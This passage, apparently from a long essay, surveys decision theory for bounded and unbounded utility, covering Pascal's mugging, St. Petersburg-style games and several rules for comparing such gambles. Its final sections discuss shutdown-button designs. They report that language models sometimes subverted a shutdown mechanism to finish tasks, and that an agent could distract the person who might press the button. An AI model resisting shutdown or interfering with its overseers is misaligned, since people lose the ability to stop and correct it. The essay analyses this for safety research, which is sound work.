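| Chance below which no prize is worth giving up 50 for certain | 1 in 3 | 1 in 20,000 |

An agent that added up units would also require a 0.5% chance in the second row, so the agent with the larger k hardly differs from it at these stakes. The agent with k = 100 is very cautious.

In general, a chance p of any prize is worth at most a guaranteed kp/(1 − p) units, or about kp if p is small. If k is 10 billion lives, the 60-bit mugger's offer is worth at most a hundred-millionth of a life. Even eternal bliss can have a utility of 1, and whether to accept Pascal's wager then depends on the probability that God exists.

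### A finite ceiling can be too high

Real machines store numbers in limited space, so it is tempting to think that they already have the protection they need. But a 64-bit floating-point number can be as large as about 10³⁰⁸. A chance of 10⁻³⁰⁰ of a payoff that large contributes

10⁻³⁰⁰ × 10³⁰⁸ = 10⁸

to the expected utility, more than a certain gain of ten million units. If the mugger's googolplex of lives is cut down to the largest number the format can hold, his 60-bit story is still worth about 10²⁹⁰ lives. It would have to be about 1,024 bits long to be worth only one. The story may well be that long, but an agent that doesn't set its probabilities by counting bits could still find it likely enough to pay.

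Kosonen (2025) points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that a very high ceiling can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. The ceiling has to be low relative to the stakes. If a designer wants the agent never to give up one certain life for a one-in-a-billion chance of anything, k can't be much more than a billion lives. But a ceiling that low distorts decisions about the roughly eight billion people alive now. With k at a billion, saving four billion of them already has a utility of 0.8, so the agent would rather do that for certain than take an 89% chance of saving all eight billion.

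### What could justify the level

Economists often use a utility function whose shape depends on one number, θ, the degree of risk aversion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses it to work out how much a society should pay for AI safety. The function has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1) if θ is above 1, and no ceiling if θ is 1 or less. So we could, in principle, derive the ceiling from how people treat ordinary risks.

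Choices about ordinary risks provide little evidence about utility at very high levels of consumption. At θ = 2, utility reaches half its ceiling when consumption is twice the baseline. At θ = 1.01, consumption must be about 10³⁰ times the baseline, and at θ = 1.001, about 10³⁰¹ times. No survey or experiment on everyday gambles could distinguish θ = 1.001 from θ = 1, where utility has no ceiling.

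The forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues from introspection that utility has a ceiling. When its author imagines a utopia and tries to improve it, each change seems to add less than the one before. For someone who valued only the number of paper clips, by contrast, another batch would always add as much as the last. The author expects the ceiling to lie above even the good futures hoped for humanity, but not wildly above them. A commenter replies that a ceiling low enough to matter in practice looks like indifference to scale, while one as high as the numbers in Pascal's mugging makes no practical difference. The commenter seems right about these two extremes, but the ceiling could also lie between them, and introspection is a poor guide to where.

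The same commenter worries about "utility death", in which an agent close to its maximum utility hardly cares about anything new. But multiplying all utilities by a positive constant changes no choice, so an agent whose possible gains have all shrunk a thousandfold pursues them as before. Its behaviour changes only if some gains shrink more than others.

### Refusing a better ticket

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working,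 and the person dies that night.

If each exchange is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts such long shots however small the chance, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A theory is timid if, however strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop in its probability that no larger payoff can make up for. They show that every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid exactly when its utility has a ceiling.

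With k = 100 years, the agent accepts five exchanges and keeps a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. With k = 1 million years, it accepts nine and keeps a 99.1% chance of a billion years. In both cases the payoff is 1,000 times k and has more than 99.9% of the maximum utility, so the agent refuses to lower the chance by another 0.1% for any number of years.

Stopping there may seem sensible for a person's own life. Beckstead and Thomas describe a harder case, in which a raffle gives a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine to save 10,000, but it will then fail 1% of the time and save only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each version saves ten times as many lives when it works and one fewer when it fails, so each seems better than the last. After 1,000 steps, the machine saves an astronomical number of lives when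 it works and nobody when it fails.

An agent with k set to a million lives accepts these changes until the machine saves 100 trillion people. It refuses the next change because it gives more weight to a 0.1% chance of losing one life than to a 9.9% chance of saving another 900 trillion.

The best defence of a ceiling on utility is that the alternatives are also bad. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory must violate one of two dominance principles, even if it doesn't use expected utility. They choose a series of prizes in which a ½ chance of the first is better than a guaranteed starting payoff, a ¼ chance of the second is better than a guaranteed first prize, and so on, with the probability halving each time. A gamble that gives each prize with its probability in the series is then better than every one of its possible outcomes, which brings back Lin's troubles. Under a few weak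 assumptions, a reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to every finite payoff.

Raising k means the agent becomes timid only at higher payoffs, but it also increases the most that a long shot can be worth to the agent by the same factor. With k at 10¹² lives, the agent is much less timid about the machine, but it values a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough payoff at up to 1,000 lives.

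Other forms of caution don't avoid this choice. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, the agent replaces each probability p of a gain with a lower weight r(p). The value of a prize y with that probability is r(p) × u(y), which still grows without limit unless u has a ceiling. An agent can also ignore small probabilities, but then its decisions depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" may be likely enough to count, while every detailed way of living those years falls below the threshold.

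Beckstead and Thomas fix this by having the agent ignore the best and worst tails of each gamble, up to a threshold probability, except to break ties. But a chance of 10⁸⁰ lives just below the threshold is then no better than a chance of one life just above it, a sudden jump that a ceiling on utility at least avoids. If the threshold is 0.00001, the agent will still give up any certain payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one.

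### The floor

The agent's utility needs a floor as well as a ceiling. Without a floor, the original mugger, who threatens to kill people, could still exploit the agent. If the utility of x years of suffering is −x/(x + k), the agent's choices about suffering mirror its choices about happy years. With k = 100 and a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years of suffering, it would accept any longer period of suffering to reduce the chance of suffering to 99.4%.

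Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about bad outcomes even less plausible than timidity about good ones, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. The only equally strong reply I see is that an agent without a floor on utility would accept a long period of certain suffering to avoid a minute chance of a much longer one.

### Value that already exists elsewhere

*Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining*, a forum discussion, suggests that a utilitarian could maximise the expected value of a bounded function of everyone's total welfare, such as its arctangent. This works for any finite population, but not for an infinite one whose total welfare is undefined. The approach also makes the agent's choices depend on the welfare of people it can't affect.

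Suppose b happy lives exist in distant galaxies whatever the agent does. With the function used above, creating x more gives a utility of (b + x)/(b + x + k). Up to a constant and a positive multiplier, this is the same as x/(x + b + k), so the agent ranks its options as if k were b + k. An agent with k = 100 needs a 34% chance of creating 10,000 lives to give up a guaranteed 50. If it learns that 999,900 happy lives exist in another galaxy, it needs only a 0.5% chance, and behaves exactly like the agent with k = 1,000,000 in the right-hand column of the first table.

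Uncertainty about the distant lives can have more extreme effects. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, another galaxy contains n happy lives with probability p. The agent can either create a trillion times n lives here, but only if those distant lives exist, or create n lives in a separate case whose probability q is less than a trillionth of p. If n is larger than k × p/q, the agent chooses the second option, even though the first offers a trillion times as many lives with over a trillion times the probability. This is because the first option only adds lives where the total is already near the ceiling.

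Kosonen's essay suggests a reply that weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Russell proved that stochastic dominance is inconsistent with the full principle that distant matters are irrelevant, so any view that keeps stochastic dominance must violate that principle, with or without a ceiling. But Kosonen points out that stochastic dominance is consistent with a weaker version of the principle, which applies only when the distant prospects are independent of the local ones. An agent with a ceiling violates this version too, as the example of the 999,900 lives shows.

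Bounded utility can also lead an agent to choose badly for the people it is supposed to help. *Tiny probabilities of vast value*, Kosonen's doctoral thesis, shows that an agent that combines bounded utility with an additive view of welfare can choose prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose k = 100 and the agent can either give two people a welfare of 50 each for certain or toss a fair coin that gives both of them 110 or both of them 0. The toss gives each person a higher expected welfare, 55, but the agent refuses it because its expected utility is 0.34, while the certain total of 100 has a utility of 0.5.

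A defender can answer that expected welfare isn't the right measure of what a gamble is worth to a person, and that cautious people would refuse the toss too. That answer resolves the conflict for this pair but not in general, because even if each person's utility has a ceiling, the total is unbounded when the population can grow without limit.

### Going to extremes near the ceiling

A ceiling on utility doesn't limit how much effort an agent will put into a small gain. Suppose an agent's only goal is for a parcel to arrive, with utility 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The parcel already has a 99.9999% chance of arriving, but sending duplicates, guarding every road and taking over the postal service might each raise that chance slightly. The agent does all three, because nothing but the parcel's arrival has any utility.

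The designer can fix this by subtracting a penalty for side effects from the agent's utility. If the penalty for taking over the postal service is 0.001, the agent won't do it to gain at most 0.000001. Because utility has a ceiling, the designer knows the largest gain that a penalty has to outweigh. The agent could also stop once it is within a chosen distance of the ceiling, as in the waiting example. The designer still has to list the side effects that matter for the first remedy, or choose the distance for the second.

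Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which the agent acts on an unlikely possibility. The people of Utopia have good records of a happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy that hid a terrible one. Suppose the happy past puts the total at 999k and the terrible one puts it near 0. One more unit then counts a million times as much if the conspiracy is real. Even if the chance of a conspiracy is only 0.1%, the agent would rather help ten million people only if the conspiracy is real than give eight billion people the same small benefit only if the records are right.

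This is a strange priority, but it has a limit. If the probability of the conspiracy were below about one in a million, the agent would not choose a plan that depended on it unless that plan helped more people than the alternative, whereas a reckless agent has no such cut-off.

### Keeping utility unbounded and restricting beliefs

Perhaps the fault lies in combining unbounded utility with the wrong beliefs. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* recounts an argument by Vann McGee in which a series of good bets adds up to a certain loss. Here is a version with a coin that lands repeatedly until it first comes up heads. Bet n goes ahead only if the first n − 1 tosses are tails:

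| Bet | Loss if toss n is heads | Gain if toss n is tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 48 | 1 |
| … | … | … | 1 |

Each bet is worth taking by itself, but an agent that accepts them all loses 1 unit whichever toss gives the first head. If the first head comes on toss 3, for example, the agent gets 3 + 8 − 12 = −1. If utility were bounded, the stakes couldn't keep growing.

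A commenter compares this to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to go to +∞ or −∞ depending on how one groups the terms. Nobody concludes from this that there must be a largest whole number, only that some series have no sum.

The same thought underlies a common reply to Christiano's impossibility results. On this view, the trouble comes from utilities that aren't integrable under the agent's probabilities, meaning that the expected size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is infinite. An unbounded utility can be integrable. For example, suppose each planet in the universe is worth 1 unit, and the chance of exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ. The number of planets has no limit, but the expected utility is

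½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2

An agent can reason normally with such beliefs. A mixture of finitely many gambles with finite expectations also has a finite expectation. A gamble with a finite expectation still has one after the agent learns something it had given a positive probability q, since learning it can multiply the expected size of the utility by at most 1/q. An infinite mixture of such gambles may not have a finite expectation, and Christiano's proofs depend on infinite mixtures. Every outcome in his gamble G has a finite utility, but G doesn't have a finite expectation, so the agent excludes it.

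In the St. Petersburg game, the agent needs little doubt about whether the bank will pay for the expected value to be finite. Suppose it thinks the bank will pay the prize for a first head on toss n with probability 1/n², and otherwise pay nothing. The game's expected value is then 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64 units, even though the agent still gives the bank one chance in 1,600 of paying a trillion-unit prize. If the probability were 1/n instead, the expected value would again be infinite.

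But the restriction fails if even one hypothesis, however unlikely, has a divergent expected utility, because the agent's overall expected utility then diverges too. Christiano also thinks his actual beliefs about the number of happy people diverge in this way, and changing them to make a sum converge would mean basing the agent's view of the facts on its values. The restriction works best for an agent that has independent reasons to think vast payoffs extremely unlikely.

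### Wakker's truncation condition

Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, restricts preferences instead of restricting beliefs directly. Fishburn had shown that Savage's axioms imply bounded utility. Wakker traces the problem to Savage's requirement that the agent rank every possible act, and he relaxes only that requirement. The agent must still rank all acts with finitely many outcomes, but it need not rank every act with infinitely many. This allows unbounded utilities, including those with a normal distribution.

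The key condition is truncation-continuity. Truncating an act from above means choosing a level and replacing every better outcome with one at that level. If an act is better than some act with finitely many outcomes, truncation-continuity requires it to remain better when truncated at some high enough level. Likewise, if it is worse, it must remain worse when its worst outcomes are raised to some low enough level.

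This works because the far tail of a finite expectation contributes almost nothing. Capping the planet example at 10 planets lowers its expected value by only 0.002, and a cap of 20 lowers it by about 0.000002. If the expected gains are infinite, the part above any finite cap is also infinite.

The condition excludes the Pasadena game. Suppose an agent values the game at 0.69 and so prefers it to a guaranteed 0. The condition requires the agent to still prefer it when its gains are capped at some high level. But any cap makes the expected gains finite and leaves the expected losses infinite, so the capped game is worse than any finite loss. The St. Petersburg game has no losses and satisfies the condition. Wakker excludes it by also requiring every admitted act to be exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes.

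Savage's seventh axiom no longer causes a contradiction, because the agent doesn't rank either S or S⁺. But the theory then provides no basis for choosing or rejecting them. This is tolerable if the agent never faces such acts, but not if all its available acts have divergent expectations.

If an agent has a universal prior and its utility is computable and unbounded, then by de Blanc's theorem none of its policies has a finite expected utility. Restricting attention to policies that do would leave it with nothing to choose from. The agent also can't simply adopt more convenient beliefs. If the probability of n planets were proportional to 1/n³, their expected number would converge, but a universal prior gives far more weight than that to huge numbers with short descriptions, such as 3↑↑↑3.

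Truncation doesn't solve the problem for an agent with a universal prior and unbounded utility. Each policy has a finite value under any fixed cap, but these values don't converge as the cap rises, and the ranking of policies may keep changing too. The agent can keep its universal prior by making one cap permanent, but someone must again justify the level chosen.

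## Comparing options without a single finite expectation

An agent that rejects a permanent cap can keep its utilities and beliefs and change the rule it uses to compare options. Two games make a good test of any such rule. The Petrograd game is the St. Petersburg game with 1 unit added to every prize, and nearly everyone judges it better than the original. The Pasadena game has no obvious value, because its weighted payoffs add up to about 0.69 in the order of the tosses and to any other number in some other order. But a rule that can't value it may also give no answer for more ordinary prospects.

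### Averaging the differences

Colyvan's relative expectation theory, from 2008, never values an option by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the agent takes the difference in utility between two options in each state of the world, weights it by the state's probability and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the first option is better. On the same tosses, the Petrograd game always pays 1 unit more than the St. Petersburg game, so the total is

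½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 1 + … = 1

and the Petrograd game is better by 1 unit. When both options have finite expectations, the rule agrees with expected utility, because the average of the differences is the difference between the averages.

The rule can't be used to value the Pasadena game on its own. If the alternative is a sure payment of 0, the differences in payoff are the game's own payoffs, and their probability-weighted sum still depends on the order of the terms.

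It also fails the first question if the two games use different coins. The Petrograd game then pays far more whenever its own coin has the longer run, and far less whenever the other coin does, so the differences have infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses. Later versions, by Colyvan and Hájek and by Christopher Meacham, remove this problem by matching outcomes by rank instead of by state. The agent compares the worst outcome of one option with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and so on. If v(P) is the payoff that lies a fraction P of the way up an option's distribution, the difference between options A and B is

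∫ (v_A(P) − v_B(P)) dP, from P = 0 to P = 1

The Petrograd game is now better by 1 no matter which coins the games use. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* defends further amendments to the Colyvan–Hájek version.

However, matching by rank can produce conflicting comparisons. In Russell's example of lives in distant galaxies, it ranks W above X and Y by 1 each, although X and Y together always create as many lives as two copies of W. Colyvan's original rule avoids this conflict by not ranking W against X.

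### Long-run averages

Kenny Easwaran proposed in 2008 that an agent should look at the average payoff over many independent plays. If the average is almost certain to be very close to some number after enough plays, that number is the option's weak expectation. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of about 0.69.

A million plays show why. About one should have its first head on toss 20, in which case the player loses 2²⁰/20, or about 52,000 units. One such play more or fewer moves the average by only 0.05. Longer runs of tails lead to much larger gains or losses but probably won't occur in a million plays. The gains and losses that do occur are in roughly the same proportions as the first 20 terms of the series.

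The expectation is "weak" because, in an endless run of plays, rare payoffs will with probability 1 repeatedly move the average arbitrarily far from 0.69, at longer and longer intervals. An agent that plays only once may also wonder why it should care about an average over plays that will never happen.

Weak expectations don't answer the first question. The average of N plays of the St. Petersburg game is typically around log₂ N, which is about 10 for a thousand plays and 20 for a million, so it doesn't approach a finite number. The Agnesi game is worse, because the average of any number of plays has the same distribution as a single play.

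### Five practical choices

Wilkinson tests these rules on choices people might really face. He replaces his model of the far future with a simpler gamble, the Aquila game, in which very large totals are equally likely to be good or bad. The chance of a total above v falls only about as fast as 1/√v, so the expectation is undefined. A skewed version makes either good or bad totals more likely.

| Choice | What it changes | Relative expectation, by rank | Weak expectation |
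|---|---|---|---|
| One breakfast cereal or another | Nothing | Equal | No answer |
| Saving a life today | Adds a fixed amount to every outcome | Better | No answer |
| Campaigning for better institutions | Makes good futures likelier than before | Better | No answer |
| Reducing the risk of extinction | Makes it likelier that there is a long future | No answer | No answer |
| Several of these at once | Any mixture of the above | No answer | No answer |

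Relative expectation can't rank the options in the fourth choice for the same reason that it can't assign a value to the Pasadena game. Changing the probability of a long future amounts to comparing that future with a sure outcome of 0. This looks like a serious defect if the model is even slightly plausible, since most decisions with long-term effects belong in the last row.

Wilkinson's preferred rule does better. The agent matches outcomes by rank, but first leaves out a small fraction ε at the bottom and the same fraction at the top:

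∫ (v_A(P) − v_B(P)) dP, from P = ε to P = 1 − ε

It then takes the limit of the result as ε goes to zero. This is the relative form of what he calls invariant value theory. On this rule, the Petrograd game beats the St. Petersburg game by 1, the Pasadena game is worth 0.69 and the symmetric Aquila game is worth 0. The rule also ranks the options in all five rows.

Wilkinson argues that trimming the two ends equally is not arbitrary, because it is the only order of summing outwards that values every symmetric prospect at its centre. This is a good reason only for an agent that already accepts symmetric risks.

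### Two costs of trimming

The rule has stranger consequences for skewed futures. Suppose the chance of a total above v is A/√v for large v, and the chance of a total below −v is B/√v. The payoff with a chance ε of something better is then (A/ε)². Adding up the payoffs between the two cuts gives, apart from a finite remainder,

(A² − B²)/ε

If A is larger than B, this grows without limit as ε shrinks. So if one option has a slightly higher A than another, its advantage eventually exceeds any fixed benefit the other offers. Wilkinson accepts that, on his rule, the slightest increase in the chance of a good long future outweighs any finite number of lives saved today.

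The squares in the formula cause the second problem. Halving the chance that there is a long future halves both A and B, and so divides the leading term by four instead of two. Wilkinson notes that the rule violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third one never changes their order. A third option Z with A = 0.3 and B = 0 shows how:

| Option | A | B | A² − B² |
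|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Even chance of X or Z | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Even chance of Y or Z | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.1125 |

Y is better than X, but a coin toss between X and Z is better than a coin toss between Y and Z. An agent that prefers the toss between X and Z will want to switch to Y if the coin gives it X. Wilkinson replies that any theory that keeps independence here must violate some other plausible condition.

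An alternative is to give up risk neutrality. If utility grows only as the cube root of value, in both directions, the Aquila game has a finite expected utility and ordinary expected utility theory ranks all five pairs. Wilkinson treats this as a surprising argument for sensitivity to risk (here, caution about gains and boldness about losses), though his own rule makes that sensitivity unnecessary. But Menger's reply to Cramér applies here too, because the expected cube root would diverge under a model with heavier tails, and only a bounded utility function avoids this problem under every model.

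### Requiring only dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney asks how much an agent could decide using only stochastic dominance. The agent rejects an option if another is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. It may choose any option it hasn't rejected.

This rule ranks the Petrograd game above the St. Petersburg game, even if the two games use different coins. It sets no price for the Pasadena game, because that game could pay more or less than any sure amount. The agent may therefore accept or refuse it at any price.

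Dominance seems to permit far too much. If a coin toss would win 2 units or lose 1, neither playing nor refusing dominates, even if the prize is raised to a million. Tarsney answers that an agent that cares about the total value in the world is also unsure how much value there is apart from its choice. Dominance then depends on each option's chance of bringing the total up to a given level, and this background uncertainty can make one option dominate another.

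A simple background makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the rest of the world's value lies more than t units above some central figure with probability ½e^(−t/s), and more than t units below it with the same probability. Its average distance from the centre is s. A gamble with net payoff Z then dominates refusing it exactly when

average of e^(−Z/s) ≤ 1

For the coin toss, the average is ½e^(1/s) + ½e^(−2/s), which is at most 1 once s reaches about 2.08. So an agent must take the bet if its uncertainty about the rest of the world has a spread of just over 2 units or more.

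Suppose a gamble costs 1 unit and has a probability p of winning a vast prize. The average is at least (1 − p)e^(1/s), because the agent loses 1 unit with probability 1 − p. For the average to be 1 or less, s must be at least about 1/p, however large the prize is. If the chance of winning is one in a billion, the spread must be about a billion times the cost before the agent has to take the gamble. The spread also limits what the agent must pay to play the St. Petersburg game. An agent with s = 1,000 must pay any price up to about 10 units, and an agent with s = 1,000,000 must pay any price up to about 20. Paying more is optional.

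This seems to me the most attractive feature of any rule here, because it allows an agent to refuse Pascal's mugger but doesn't require it to. Tarsney wants the same verdict for attempts to protect a future of perhaps 10⁵² lives when the chance of success is 10⁻³⁰.

The result depends on the shape of the background uncertainty, however. If it is normally distributed, no gamble with any chance of a loss dominates refusing it, because a loss multiplies the probability of extremely low totals by a factor that grows as the totals get lower. An agent that cares only about its own bank balance may also know that balance exactly, and it is then free to refuse excellent bets. Tarsney grants that it looks implausible that uncertainty about the rest of the world could determine what an agent must do, but he defends the conclusion.

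### Ignoring small probabilities

Another old proposal is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli and lists d'Alembert, Buffon and Borel among its later supporters. Monton (2019) defends it in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility*, objecting that expected utility theory makes agents fanatical.

With a threshold of one in a thousand, the agent ignores a first head on toss 10 or later. The St. Petersburg game is then worth 9 units, the Petrograd game almost 10 and the Pasadena game 0.75. With a threshold of one in a million, the values are 19, almost 20 and 0.72. The rule settles both questions, but the St. Petersburg game's value depends almost entirely on the threshold. The rule also violates dominance, because an agent with the one-in-a-thousand threshold gives no value to an extra unit received only when the first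 head is on toss 10 or later.

Here too, the result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose the agent watches ten further coin tosses that have nothing to do with the game. Each combination of a prize and a pattern of those tosses has a probability of at most ½ × 1/1,024, or 1 in 2,048. This is below the threshold of one in a thousand, so the agent ignores the whole game. It could merge outcomes with equal utility before applying the threshold, but that fails if each pattern adds a slightly different fraction of a penny to the prize. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by cutting off the best and worst tails of the whole distribution, but their method produces the sudden jumps already described.

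Repeated choices raise a similar problem. An agent that ignores a 0.0009 chance of death will take that risk for a trivial reward, but if it does so a thousand times, it has a 59% chance of dying. It would refuse those same risks if it considered all thousand choices together. Someone therefore has to specify both how finely to divide the outcomes and how many choices to group together.

### Accepting long shots

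Goodsell (2023) would rather keep unbounded utility and accept its consequences. *Unbounded Utility* defines utility as unbounded if, for any probability, however small, some outcome is important enough to justify sacrificing one's life for that chance of it. Many plausible ethical theories imply this, including any that values each additional happy life equally.

He fairly objects that the rules above, such as relative expectation, may well be correct but shouldn't be taken as basic principles, so their supporters have few arguments to offer someone who doubts them. He starts instead from axioms that seem obvious, stays as close as possible to the classical theories, and proves that the resulting system is consistent. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) is the journal version of this project.

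Consistency is an achievement because unbounded utilities easily produce contradictions, but it shows only that an agent could hold these preferences without contradicting itself. Goodsell acknowledges that any such theory will have counterintuitive consequences. For example, it must reject the countable version of the sure-thing principle.

The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* makes a similar attempt, claiming to revise Savage's axioms so that they allow unbounded utilities and admit the St. Petersburg game as a "second-class" act, much as mathematicians admit functions with infinite integrals.

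Wilkinson argues that any truly risk-neutral theory must rank the St. Petersburg game above every finite payment, so he doesn't expect a faithful extension of expected value to avoid long shots. Ord also accepts that his theory is fanatical. His best guess is that the remedy lies in limits on what morality can demand, so that declining a long shot might be permissible even if taking it would be better. That could help a person who feels overburdened, but it wouldn't change the choice of a program that always picks the best option it can find.

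### Infinite numbers with arithmetic

Ord's theory gives the St. Petersburg game an infinite value that the agent can halve, double and compare with other values. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which include the real numbers and also infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Infinite sequences of real numbers represent the hyperreals, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. If the terms of one sequence are larger than the corresponding terms of another from some position onwards, the first sequence represents the larger number.

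To value the St. Petersburg game, Ord goes through the prize levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, adding what each contributes to the expectation. Each power of two from 2 upwards contributes 1, and the other levels contribute nothing. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, and the total up to level N is log₂ N rounded down. So the game is worth log₂ ω rounded down, which is infinite but far smaller than ω. A 50% chance of playing the game is worth half as much, so the two options no longer tie.

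The order of the sum still matters. Adding by toss instead of by prize gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which equals ω. The same game can have two very different infinite values, so Ord has to choose one method.

The Petrograd game exposes a further problem. Its prizes are 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on, and the running totals compare as follows:

| Prizes counted up to | St. Petersburg | Petrograd |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2.75 |
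| 8 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.875 |
| 15 | 3 | 3.875 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.875 |
| 17 | 4 | 4.9375 |

From level 3 onwards, the Petrograd game is ahead except at powers of 2. There are infinitely many of these, so neither sequence stays ahead for good. To settle such cases, mathematicians use a free ultrafilter, a consistent choice of which infinite sets of positions count as "large". Ord calls a claim determinately true only if it holds for every ultrafilter. Some ultrafilters count the powers of 2 as large and others don't, so by that standard his first method doesn't rank the better game higher.

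Ord recognises that his method handles shifted and rescaled payoffs badly, and he suggests adding up payoffs by rank from probability 0 to 1, as the other rules do. If the sum stops at 1 − 1/ω, the Petrograd game is better than the St Petersburg game by 1 − 1/ω, infinitesimally less than 1, and doubling every prize exactly doubles the value. The Pasadena game's value is infinitesimally close to 0.69 if the sum leaves out equal shares at the top and bottom of the ranking.

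Infinite values break the continuity axiom in its usual form. Any ordinary chance of ω, however small, is worth more than the St. Petersburg game. In the earlier example with a cheque for one dollar, a cheque for two dollars and an infinitely good prize, let the prize be worth ω. The agent is indifferent when the probability p of the prize satisfies

(1 − p) × 1 + p × ω = 2

so p is 1/(ω − 1). This is infinitesimal, so continuity holds only if the agent can use infinitesimal probabilities.

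Eddy Chen and Daniel Rubio (2020) instead use surreal numbers, another system that contains the real numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones. If salvation is worth ω, a coin toss for it is worth about ω/2, so Hájek's mixed strategies no longer tie with wagering outright. An agent using surreals still needs a rule for adding infinitely many terms before it can value either test game. Ord lists a surreal version of his theory as future work.

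### Values in layers

A simpler system ranks goods in layers, like Maggie's aquarium and park, and uses the lower layer only to break ties in the layer above. Decision theorists call such utilities lexicographic, because dictionaries order words by the first letter, then by the second.

Layers alone don't help with the two test games, since each layer still needs a finite expectation. As Ord points out, a short list of layers also can't represent values like log₂ ω, which are larger than any finite number but smaller than every ordinary fraction of ω.

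Layers can still seem reasonable in some decisions. Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, describes a patient who can do nothing and die within weeks, or have an operation that leads either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. Lehmann argues that it isn't irrational to prefer any chance of the long life, however small, to the certain few weeks. This preference violates continuity, but it doesn't require any outcome to be better than the long life. The long life can therefore have infinite value and also the highest value, in which case there is nothing more valuable to gamble it on.

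In Lehmann's own system, lower goods don't even break ties, because one value counts as larger than another only if the difference is more than an infinitesimal share of the larger value. With Ord's infinite value for the St. Petersburg game, the Petrograd game's extra unit is only an infinitesimal share of the total, so the Petrograd game would be no better.

Lexicographic agents consider lower layers only when options tie exactly on the top layer, which almost never happens in practice. Suppose the patient's chance of surviving the operation is 0.5 in a pleasant ward and 0.500000000001 in an unbearable one. A patient whose top layer is survival must choose the unbearable ward. The choice of a meal, a visitor or a television programme also changes the chance of survival slightly, so the top layer determines those choices too.

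Treating near-ties as ties seems an easy repair, but it produces cycles. Let the agent ignore differences of less than 1 unit on the top layer:

| Option | Top layer | Lower layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 |

A beats B on the lower layer, and B beats C in the same way. But C beats A on the top layer, where they differ by more than 1. Rounding the top values to a fixed grid avoids this cycle, but then a tiny change across a grid line can outweigh any difference on the lower layer.

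### A shutdown command on the top layer

The clearest application to AI is *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), where "non-Archimedean" means that some values are infinitely larger than others. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon want an agent that shuts down when a person presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. They are motivated partly by experiments in which language models such as Grok 4 and GPT-5 sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

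Benavoli and colleagues start with an agent whose utility is the sum of two parts, one for the shutdown instruction and the other for the task. If the shutdown part is fixed, the agent has a standing preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, and will act on that preference. They make this part depend on what the person says, so that shutting down is good after "shut down" and bad after "don't shut down". They also put the instruction on a layer above the task, so that evading it is impermissible whatever the task offers. They suggest that the developer's instructions could outrank the user's in the same way.

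The layered design rules out trading obedience for task performance, but it is less clear that safety requires such a design. If every task is worth between 0 and T, a finite penalty larger than T stops the agent from evading a command it has certainly received. To stop it from accepting even a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of disobeying, the finite penalty must exceed a billion times T. For any finite list of acts, some finite penalty gives the same ranking as a separate layer. The infinite gap matters only if task utility has no ceiling, or if the agent must refuse every possible trade.

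Refusing every trade has the same effect as it had on the patient. Suppose someone asks a robot for coffee, and walking to the kitchen makes the robot slightly less likely to hear a later shutdown command. If the top layer measures the probability of obeying, the robot never leaves the room. Benavoli and colleagues could avoid this by having the top layer classify acts instead, forbidding any that evade a command already received and treating all others as equal. The robot can then fetch the coffee. But if the robot is unsure whether some act counts as evasion, the top layer has to compare probabilities again.

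Giving obedience to a command top priority also doesn't remove the incentive to prevent the command. Before anyone presses the button, a robot with a task to finish can increase its expected utility on the lower layer by distracting the person who might press it. The top layer would have to forbid that too, which again requires judging what counts as interference. Nobody has shown that the language models in the shutdown experiments were maximising a utility that a designer could divide into layers. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on instructions is hard to learn from preference data.

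### Which rules a program could follow

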